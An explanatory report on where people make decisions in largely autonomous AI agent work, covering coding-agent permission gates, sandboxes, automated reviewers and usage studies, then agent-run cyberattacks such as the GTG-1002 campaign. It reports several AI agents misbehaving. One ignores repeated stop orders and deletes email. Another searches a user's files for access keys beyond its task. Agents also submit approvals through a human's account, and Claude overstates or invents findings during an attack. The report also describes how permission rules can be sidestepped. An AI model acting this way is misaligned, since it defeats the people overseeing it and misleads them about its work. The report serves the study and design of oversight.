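# Human decision points in largely autonomous AI agent workflows

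## How an agent runs and where a person can step in

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal, choosing its own next steps. A human decision point is a moment when what happens next depends on a person's choice, such as what task to set, whether to let an action go ahead, or whether to accept the result. Between these points the agent works alone, sometimes taking dozens of actions in a row.

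Most of the evidence comes from programming. Software developers were the first to use agents at scale, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put software engineering at nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public API. Much of the data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes its rival, Codex. Both companies gain if customers conclude that they can safely let an agent work unsupervised.

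### The loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines agents as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An agent's language model can only produce text. A program around it, called the harness, sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model responds with either plain text or a tool call, which is a request for software to take one action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model receives in the next round. The model uses that result to choose its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

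Human control over single actions depends on the model proposing them and the harness executing them. The harness can then hold a proposed action until someone has looked at it.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small job through the cycle. A developer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. The agent runs the project's tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its last message reports that it has fixed the bug and contains no tool call, so the loop ends. On a larger job the agent may begin with a written plan, but the cycle is the same.

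In a team, the developer or the agent usually then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code, and a colleague reads it before someone merges it.

### Five places to decide

Before the loop starts, the developer sets the task and the permissions. A request as short as this one leaves much unspecified, including whether the agent may rewrite the tests to make them pass. Permissions are more exact. A Claude Code user can write rules that allow a tool, forbid it, or require approval for each use. The harness checks prohibitions first, so a broad ban overrides a narrow exception. The developer can also cap the number of rounds. With a cap of two, the agent in the example would have read the faulty code and stopped before changing it.

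Many developers don't change these settings, so the vendor's default matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on several subscription plans would auto-approve actions, running them without asking the user. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges risky. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, current versions start interactive sessions this way on every plan, with exceptions for some organisations and settings.

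The developer may also want to see a plan before the agent edits anything. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads, explores and writes a proposal, and in most configurations the harness blocks edits until the user answers. The user can approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit by hand, or send it back for changes. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system in which the person and the agent edit the plan together, with separate controls for approving actions and checking the final answer.

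A person approves a single action through a permission prompt. If the developer in the example works in Manual mode, the first prompt appears at the first step, when the harness displays the command that runs the tests and waits. The developer can accept it, accept it and choose "don't ask again" for similar commands, accept it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the developer refuses and types a comment, the model receives the comment as the reason and continues working. A refusal without a comment normally stops the agent until the developer gives it a new instruction. For a shell command, the "don't ask again" answer also applies to later sessions on the same project.

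Either the agent or the developer can interrupt a run. The agent might find that the login code and the tests use different session lengths and ask which is right. The developer might see the agent working in unrelated files and step in. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes two ways for the developer to interrupt. Pressing Escape cancels the running tool call at once, while a typed correction waits for the current calls to finish and reaches the model before its next step. Permission settings matter here too, because auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

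The last step is accepting the agent's work. *Review output from Copilot*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, describes this step for the company's agent, Copilot. If a project requires approvals, approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count, so another reviewer must approve the change before it is merged. By default, someone must also click a button before the project's automated workflows run on the change, because those workflows can have access to passwords and keys.

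The reviewer at this stage does not have to be a person. In September 2026, GitHub gave administrators the option, off by default, of counting an approval by Copilot's own reviewer toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Elsewhere, agents have filled the role without any such option. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of one small financial-technology startup that had begun to require review by someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges that followed, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The company's records would have shown a human approval for each of those 71 merges.

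*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation and legal terms of four coding agents and found that a person's approval records that someone with authority gave it, but not what that person understood.

### Gates, instructions and monitoring

A permission prompt is one kind of approval gate, which blocks the agent until a person or an automated check allows it to continue. Telling an agent to ask first does not enforce a stop. Willison reproduces an account by Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, who told an agent built on the software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to make room. The summary omitted her instruction,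 and the agent began clearing out mail. It continued even as she sent three orders to stop within a few minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* covers the same case.

That setup had no check between the model's request to delete and the deletion. Her instruction and her orders to stop were both text for the model to take into account. Anthropic warns its users that compaction can lose detailed early instructions. It also says that instructions influence what the model attempts, while permission rules determine what the harness will run.

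Gates can also fail to stop the actions they are meant to block. Claude Code's rules for shell commands match the text of the command, so a rule that forbids commands beginning with "git push" (which uploads code) doesn't block the same push when an option is placed between "git" and "push". Anthropic therefore tells users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary.

Unlike a gate, monitoring does not make the agent wait. A developer can watch the agent's commands as they run, or a second model can read the logs overnight, and either can cover every action. Anthropic argues from its usage data that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that it does not require approving every action. The argument is persuasive for a long coding job, where step-by-step approval soon becomes impractical. But it assumes that the person notices a problem in time, and even someone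 who notices almost at once, as Yue did, needs a stop that works.

Farrag and Saber usefully sort these arrangements by whether a mechanism compels a check and, separately, whether a person performs it. At the merge, two of their four tools compelled a person to act, one allowed an agent to approve changes below a risk threshold the customer had set, and one only advised a review. Describing all four as having "a human in the loop" would hide most of these differences.

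*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, lists three ways a person can step in: approval before an action, review after it, and escalation, in which the agent runs freely until some risk signal passes the decision to a person. Only a decision before the action can prevent harm, but a later reviewer has better information. The reviewer of the login fix can read the actual edit and see the tests pass, while someone approving the plan could only guess at both. Waiting to review a file edit carries almost no risk, but if a command deletes customer records, the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone reviews it.

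### Sandboxes and reversibility

Designers can also reduce the number of decisions by limiting what the agent can affect. A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that typically confines the agent's edits to one folder and cuts off its network access. A lecturer at UT Austin separates the question of what the agent can touch from the question of when it must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the same division in Codex, which by default works freely inside the boundary and requests approval to cross it. OpenAI presents this partly as a remedy for approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many similar ones.

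*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. An automated reviewer assessed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The OpenAI team acknowledges that the proportions depend on the work and on where the sandbox boundary lies.

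The team also acknowledges that a reviewer at the boundary never sees what happens inside it. In the running example, an edit to auth.ts that weakened the password check would not cross the boundary, so it would not trigger a request. The colleague reading the pull request would be the first person who could catch it.

A colleague who finds a bad code edit after the agent has made it can still have it reversed. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves a snapshot of the code at each user request, and the user can rewind to it. The snapshots don't cover changes to databases, live websites or other remote systems. Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 0.8%, or about 8,000, were irreversible. The estimate is rough because Claude classified the calls one at a time, and sampling individual calls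 gives extra weight to jobs with long runs of file edits.

Reversibility is the most common basis for deciding which actions need a person, though few writers rely on it alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would always require approval for irreversible actions. The other factors it lists are whether the action affects outside systems or other people, how confident the agent is about what the user meant, what the action costs, and whether it is new in that setting. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) would let low-risk navigation proceed with logging and a later check, and reserve previews and explicit approval for actions such as payments, deletions and permission changes.

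Reading a file should require approval in at least one kind of case, although the *Guide* counts it among the reversible actions that generally need none. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the user's configuration files for other access keys. The search altered nothing, but it was overreach, an action beyond what the user had asked for or authorised, and a key can't be recalled once it has left the machine.

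### Misses and false alarms

A person or program that reviews an agent's actions can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions the reviewer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions the reviewer stops. A reviewer who approves everything has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, and one who refuses everything has the reverse. Between those extremes, a reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually let through fewer dangerous actions but stop more harmless ones.

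Because dangerous actions are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate produces many unnecessary stops. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and that a reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous actions and wrongly stops 10% of the harmless ones. The reviewer catches nine dangerous actions but also stops 99 harmless ones, so only one stop in twelve is justified. If each stop goes to a person, that person spends most of their time confirming that harmless actions are harmless, which leaves them poorly prepared to recognize a dangerous one.

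Approval rates are easy to misread. A user who approves nearly every prompt may be careless, or may be correctly judging requests that are almost all harmless. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, and nobody records this in ordinary use.

If people are to decide only a few things, the candidates include the task and its permissions, which limit everything that follows, and any irreversible actions. Another is the finished work, the last checkpoint before a change reaches other people. Monitoring could also concentrate on these moments, because consequences are largest there and someone can still act on a warning. But a permission prompt shows one command, while harm can build up over many steps that each look innocent, or inside a sandbox where no prompt appears. The harness also does not always run what the person approved, and *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*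 cites a taxonomy of six ways in which what runs can differ from what was approved. How far to concentrate oversight depends on how well people judge at those moments and how much of the harm arises elsewhere.

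## Where people step in during ordinary agent work

Anthropic's study of agent use, published in February 2026, drew on two kinds of records. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow a session from start to finish. For agents that other firms build on Anthropic's models, they sampled 998,481 individual tool calls but had no reliable way to link them into sessions.

Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading customers' conversations, so they had Claude read them instead. For each call, Claude read the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, then estimated things like how complex the goal was and whether a person was involved.

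By this method, 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval. Anthropic regards its figures for human involvement as upper bounds because, in a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. A transcript can include a person's words without that person directing anything, as when an agent's job is to moderate users' messages. The figures are upper bounds only on the involvement that shows up in a transcript, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later in systems that Anthropic can't see.

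People were less involved in more complex work. Claude found a person involved in 87% of calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. It couldn't test the second explanation because it can't tell how experienced these users are. These averages also don't show whether a person was involved in the 0.8% of actions that appeared irreversible, where involvement would matter most.

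### How long agents work alone

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

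The rise in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that model capability was not the only cause, and that growing trust among heavy users also contributed. That is plausible, but turn length is a rough measure of independence. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and a slow test suite makes a turn longer. The mix of users was also changing, since their number doubled between January and mid-February.

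Data from outside the company look similar. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected session logs from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions, over two-thirds of them from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses private data on Claude Code activity, also found sessions were very short on average, but the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

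These figures mostly describe people working interactively with an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, excludes non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity. Jobs that a script starts overnight presumably run much longer without a human decision.

Even a short turn can contain many decisions. In the later study, a typical session had about four turns, and each user message led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, which cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands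 to run. The agent took about eight actions per message when users kept control of execution and about 16 when it controlled the planning.

Users don't make all of these planning decisions at the start. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 sessions in Cursor and GitHub Copilot in which developers rarely specified the task up front. Instead, they refined their requests and managed the agent throughout the session. A safeguard that focused on the opening request would therefore miss much of what users tell an agent to do.

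Between August and December 2025, Anthropic staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that intervening less did no harm, but the evidence is limited because the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, Claude itself judged success, and Anthropic's employees know the tool unusually well.

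### Why agents stop and why people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude group the reasons behind 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were these:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Why the user interrupted |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches (35%) | To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) |
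| To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) | The user had enough help to continue alone (7%) |
| To ask for missing passwords, keys or access (12%) | The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing or deployment (7%) |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting (11%) | To change the requirements (5%) |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was a request for approval. More often, the agent stopped to ask for the user's preference, or for information or access it lacked. These stops are human decision points too, so an account of oversight that covered only approvals would omit most human decision points.

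About a third of the interruptions corrected the agent or gave it information it needed. In many of the others, the user had lost patience or already had what they wanted, so an interruption is weak evidence that someone caught a mistake. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons for interrupting.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company sees this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty. It acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

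Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. In their logs, Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 4.5%. Different counting methods may explain part of the disagreement. *SWE-chat*'s example of a clarification is a call to Claude Code's question tool, which shows the user a set of options. Anthropic's classifier read whole transcripts, so it could also have counted questions in ordinary text. The users differ as well. The *SWE-chat* sessions come from 589 early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own project. Until someone counts both in the same way, it remains unclear whether agents ask more often than people interrupt.

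In 14.7% of interrupted turns in the *SWE-chat* logs, the agent's last tool call before the interruption was the one that ends plan mode, although such calls make up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent after it finishes a plan and before it changes any code. In some of these cases, users may have been declining a plan that Claude Code had asked them to approve. Either way, they stepped in when changing course took little work.

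Users mostly corrected the agent after it had finished a turn. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken, and interrupted about a tenth as often. The 46% figure is approximate because a small language model labeled which messages were pushback, and its labels matched those of human experts on only 79 of 100 test prompts. The logs also leave out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

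Users also filtered the agent's code when they chose what to commit, or save to the project's history. In sessions where the agent had written some of the committed code, they dropped about 30% of the lines it had produced. They kept a larger share when the agent had written virtually all the code than when they had written some of it themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's code may have been better in those sessions, or users may have checked it less carefully.

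### Do experienced users watch more closely?

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation for both trends is that new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic uses this finding to argue against requiring a person to approve every action.

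Another explanation in the study, one of several, is that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone is watching. In Anthropic's data, people interrupt more on complex tasks, so a shift toward such tasks would raise the interruption rate by itself.

Its later study offers an indirect check. Claude rated users' expertise from how they worked in each session, not from how many sessions they had completed. Each message led to about 12 actions in expert sessions and five in novice ones, or 140% more for experts. After the researchers controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step on the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 40% over the four steps from novice to expert. Much of the difference in how far people let the agent run therefore seems to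 come from what they were working on and which model they used.

Another explanation is Claude Code's default, which at the time required approval for each action. Some of the later rise in auto-approval may be new users finding the setting they would have preferred from the start. The default could also affect how often people interrupt. Users who see a permission prompt can refuse a bad action there, while those on auto-approve have to interrupt, so a shift to auto-approve would produce more interruptions even if the amount of correction stayed the same.

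The experienced users may also have worked differently from the start, because they used the agent so heavily. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

The two averages also don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns pass without an interruption, and we can't tell from the data whether the user was watching and satisfied or simply away. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in to correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

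The *SWE-chat* logs support a more modest version of Anthropic's account. Users who left nearly all the coding to the agent interrupted and pushed back about as often as those who wrote code alongside it, so delegating the work did not make them passive. But most of that pushback came after a turn had ended, so it shows that people looked at results, not that they monitored the agent as it ran.

Anthropic has good evidence that experienced users approve fewer actions individually and still intervene, but it has not shown that they monitor more closely. Auto mode became the default in August 2026, which could help separate the effect of experience from the effect of settings. Interruption rates in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly steady from January to September, but only the last few weeks of that period came after the change.

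Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not carry over to other fields. Developers can run code and compare versions before release. But in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it, and a supervisor who steps in only when something looks wrong may be too late.

### What developers say they check

Usage logs don't show what people were paying attention to. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people directly, interviewing 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, and over half of the survey respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages are self-reported and describe only this group, and many questions allowed several answers.

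About 77% of respondents said they took more care when checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Some interviewees were also more careful at work than on personal projects.

People supervised agents less closely as requests became familiar. A third said they had grown less careful about permission requests over time, and nearly as many watched the agent less once it had proved reliable. Several interviewees relaxed when the agent ran in a sandbox. Deadlines also made people less careful, with less justification. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something, reading none of the code, and shipping it once it passed a test.

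About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. People probably overstate their diligence in surveys like this one, so the real rates of skimming and default approval are likely higher.

Most respondents (69%) said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works, which fits Anthropic's picture of active monitoring. But 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let the agent run with little monitoring. These groups overlap, and the interviews suggest that the same person moves between approaches depending on the risk, the deadline and how much they trust the agent.

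Salerno and colleagues also found that 98% of people were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 82% were more willing to grant permissions when the agent worked in an isolated environment. But 62% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 59% to email or other personal information, and 56% to administrator rights over the machine. Some interviewees also kept particular jobs for themselves, such as installing drivers or changing system settings.

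Developers objected less strongly to deletion: 69% were less likely to allow it, but only 23% ruled it out. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, software that keeps earlier versions of code, to recover from mistakes. Developers were firmest in refusing actions that involved secrets or control of the machine, so a system that involved people only in destructive actions would miss what many of these developers care about most. For example, searching a user's files for access keys requires only read access.

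Permissions also failed to match what users wanted. One interviewee asked an agent to change a single project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and tried a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues argue that tools should let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

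### When agents outnumber the people watching them

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) identify human attention as the bottleneck when one person runs several agents. Their study of Anthropic's workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person.

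Waiting is not necessarily a problem, since an idle agent may cost little. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. How much the agents produce does matter for oversight. Hochstein reports that an employee in marketing and communications, reading 250 words a minute, would need 12 hours to read a week's output from their agents. An employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

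Employees therefore have to choose what to look at, with little help from the agents. One engineer compared the agents to children who sound as alarmed about needing a juice box opened as about a cut finger. Hochstein traces this to a long-standing problem in automation: the agents have no good model of what the engineer is doing, so they can't judge when an interruption is worthwhile. Some staff have responded by building an agent to sort other agents' requests. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

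Vendors are also reducing the number of requests that reach a person. Cursor, which sells a code editor with a built-in agent, has an automated reviewer that blocks about 4% of the actions it checks. The agent can often find another way to proceed after a block, and users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer.

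## Where people step in when agents carry out cyberattacks

People who use agents to break into computer systems also keep some decisions for themselves. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how one group divided the work between people and agents. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that ran on Claude Code and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

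In a case Anthropic had identified that June, people directed the intrusions throughout. GTG-1002 instead built software that assigned tasks to a group of Claude agents, tracked their progress and paused for human input at a few set points.

### Who decided what in the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases, and people made the important decisions in four of them:

| Phase | What the agents did | What people decided |
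|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Surveying the targets | Mapped systems and looked for weak points at several organisations at once | Almost nothing once the survey had begun |
| 3. Finding a way in | Found and tested weaknesses, then wrote up the results | Whether to go ahead and break in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and keys and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
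| 5. Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by their value as intelligence | Which data to take and keep |
| 6. Writing up | Recorded the whole operation | Nothing during the write-up, though people apparently passed the access on to other teams later |

Phases 3, 4 and 5 each had an approval gate. In phase 3, for example, a person reviewed what the agents had found before letting them break in. Anthropic doesn't explain why the group placed the gates there, but one likely reason is that each approval came just before the operation became more intrusive, when a mistake was more likely to alert the victim. The division of decisions also resembles ordinary programming with agents, where users make most of the planning decisions and agents make most of the execution decisions.

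The report's account of phase 4 is inconsistent. According to its overview, people authorised the use of stolen credentials to move through a network. According to its detailed description, the agents tried those credentials across the victim's systems on their own, while people reviewed the collected credentials and authorised entry only to especially sensitive systems. If the detailed description is right, much of the movement happened without anyone's approval.

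People also made some decisions late. In Anthropic's example from phase 5, the agent had logged in to a database, downloaded the contents and ranked them before anyone approved what to take. That approval determined what the group would keep, but it came after most of the intrusion.

### How much of the work people did

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work (the hands-on steps of the attack) and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. Its public summary adds that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report doesn't give a count but describes about five decisions: which target to attack, whether to break in, whether to use stolen credentials, whether to enter sensitive systems, and which data to take.

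The full report also gives times for two tasks. In the first, an agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, then breaking in and looking around once a person had approved. The person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In the second, an agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

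In the first example, the human share of the working time is between 0.8% (2 minutes out of 242) and 14% (10 minutes out of 70). In the second, it is between 1.4% (5 minutes out of 365) and 14% (20 minutes out of 140). The low figures assume the quickest review and the longest job, and the high figures assume the slowest review and the shortest job. If longer jobs also took longer to review, the share was about 3 to 5%.

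That is lower than Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20%, which presumably also covers work outside the two examples, such as setting up each campaign. Time is a poor measure of control, because someone who spends ten minutes deciding which data to steal sets the goal for several hours of an agent's work.

### Why the group still needed people

According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings during the campaign and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

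The operators don't seem to have done that checking at the approval gates. In two to ten minutes, a person can read a summary and notice something implausible, but can hardly test the findings behind it. The AI whose findings were in doubt also wrote the summary. Either the operators checked the results at some other point, or they approved some attempts based on false information and learned of the errors when those attempts failed.

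Agents can easily learn by trial and error in some phases of an attack, but not at all in others. An attempted break-in either works or fails, which gives the agent clear feedback. There is no similar feedback on whether a stolen file is valuable, or whether taking it is worth the risk of discovery. It should therefore be easier to remove a person from the decision to break in than from the choice of targets or data.

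### Doubts about the evidence

Few people outside Anthropic can check any of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont and others criticised the report for containing no internet addresses, file names or logs that would let other defenders recognise the group in their own systems. Another researcher, Dan Tentler, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than other users did. MITRE, a non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, has an entry on the campaign, but it draws on Anthropic's account and so is not independent confirmation.

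The 80 to 90% estimate is the weakest part of Anthropic's account. Anthropic bases it on the pace, volume and patterns of requests, but doesn't explain how it calculated a percentage from them. It argues that thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, prove that the AI was working autonomously. That rate does show that nobody typed each command, but ordinary attack scripts also run faster than anyone can type, and speed isn't evidence of who chose the goal. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its data would miss any planning the operators did elsewhere, and the true human share may be higher.

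The account of who approved what is more credible, because the approvals presumably reached Claude as messages that Anthropic could read. Anthropic's disclosure could help the company, which sells AI and urges defenders to adopt it, but could also hurt it by revealing that its own product had done most of the work in a spying operation.

### What people still did in late 2026

By late 2026, several security companies had published cases of their own, and in most a person still directed the attack. These companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Much of their evidence comes from servers that attackers had left open to the internet, so careless attackers are probably over-represented.

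Four of the accounts come from Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Dekel and Fakterman tracked campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026). Faisal summarises their findings on more than ten such campaigns between July and September (*Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, 2026). A person set the objective, gained the first access and made the strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to target a payment system. The agent explored the network, collected credentials, extended its own access and tried another approach when one failed.

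These attackers did the first break-in themselves, whereas GTG-1002 had its agents do it once a person approved. But Faisal's summary doesn't mention the agent needing approval for anything after the attackers handed over to it. The person gave orders and the agent reported back, which is more like interrupting a coding agent with a new instruction than approving its requests.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attacks that used Cairn, an open-source agent framework. According to EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026), human operators ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or retrieved data at 10 of them.

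In a ransom attack that Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) investigated in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker left the execution to agents once inside the network. The agents finished in under ten hours what the investigators estimate would take human teams about two weeks. The attacker also had the agents write an 80-page report on the victim's security, and the attacker took part in the ransom negotiations. Some of the evidence for the AI's role comes from the attacker's statements in those negotiations, and the attacker had good reason to sound formidable. The investigators also found technical traces of AI use, including simultaneous calls to several models.

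In the remaining Unit 42 case, the operator had more success working by hand than leaving an agent to work alone. Unit 42 recovered the log of a session from May 2026 in which the operator gave the agent its initial task, and found no further instructions. The agent picked a product to attack, gave up on it, researched alternatives and chose another. It found three systems running vulnerable versions but got into none of them. Working by hand, the same operator took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. The operator also worked by hand on the most persistent effort, a several-day attack on a government body in Malaysia.

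The agent also exposed the operation. While carrying out a command from the operator, it made the operator's entire workspace public, including access keys, target lists and the logs of its own sessions. The operator had configured several coding tools to run without asking for approval, so may not have seen a prompt that could have revealed the mistake. Unit 42 nevertheless considers the failed attacks a near miss, because only the targets' settings stopped them. That is a fair warning about less well-configured systems, but the person was responsible for every success in this case.

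A case from Japan had more automation. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes what the security company TrendAI found on three attackers' servers. On the first, an open-source tool called CyberStrikeAI had divided the work among 44 agents, from the initial survey to the theft of data and the final report. In a short period in October, it checked for weaknesses at at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. It produced a report on each in the same format, which TrendAI took as evidence that the platform had generated them without an operator writing notes along the way. Someone still had to install the platform and choose its targets, but little is known about what that person did afterwards. The 19 reports also don't establish how many organisations the agents got into.

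People did far more in the other two cases. One attacker led the operation personally, used AI for planning and tool-building, and stole land and business records, credentials and email data. The other, an experienced operator who had run at least six campaigns since January, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. Full automation was available by October, but some attackers still worked largely by hand.

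### Google's fully automated attack

In early September 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign from around the same time in which a person supplied a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The AI planned and carried out a mass theft of credentials in under six hours.

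On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group announced in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic attacks had crossed "a significant threshold". The report centres on a system that Google named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the system monitors security fixes to popular web software, infers what flaw each fix repairs and uses that flaw in attacks without human approval.

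People still built the system and set it up. A Russian-language comment in its settings file marks where the user enters the access keys for the AI models. Victim data suggests the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education, so someone probably also chose this type of target, but nobody appears to have approved each site.

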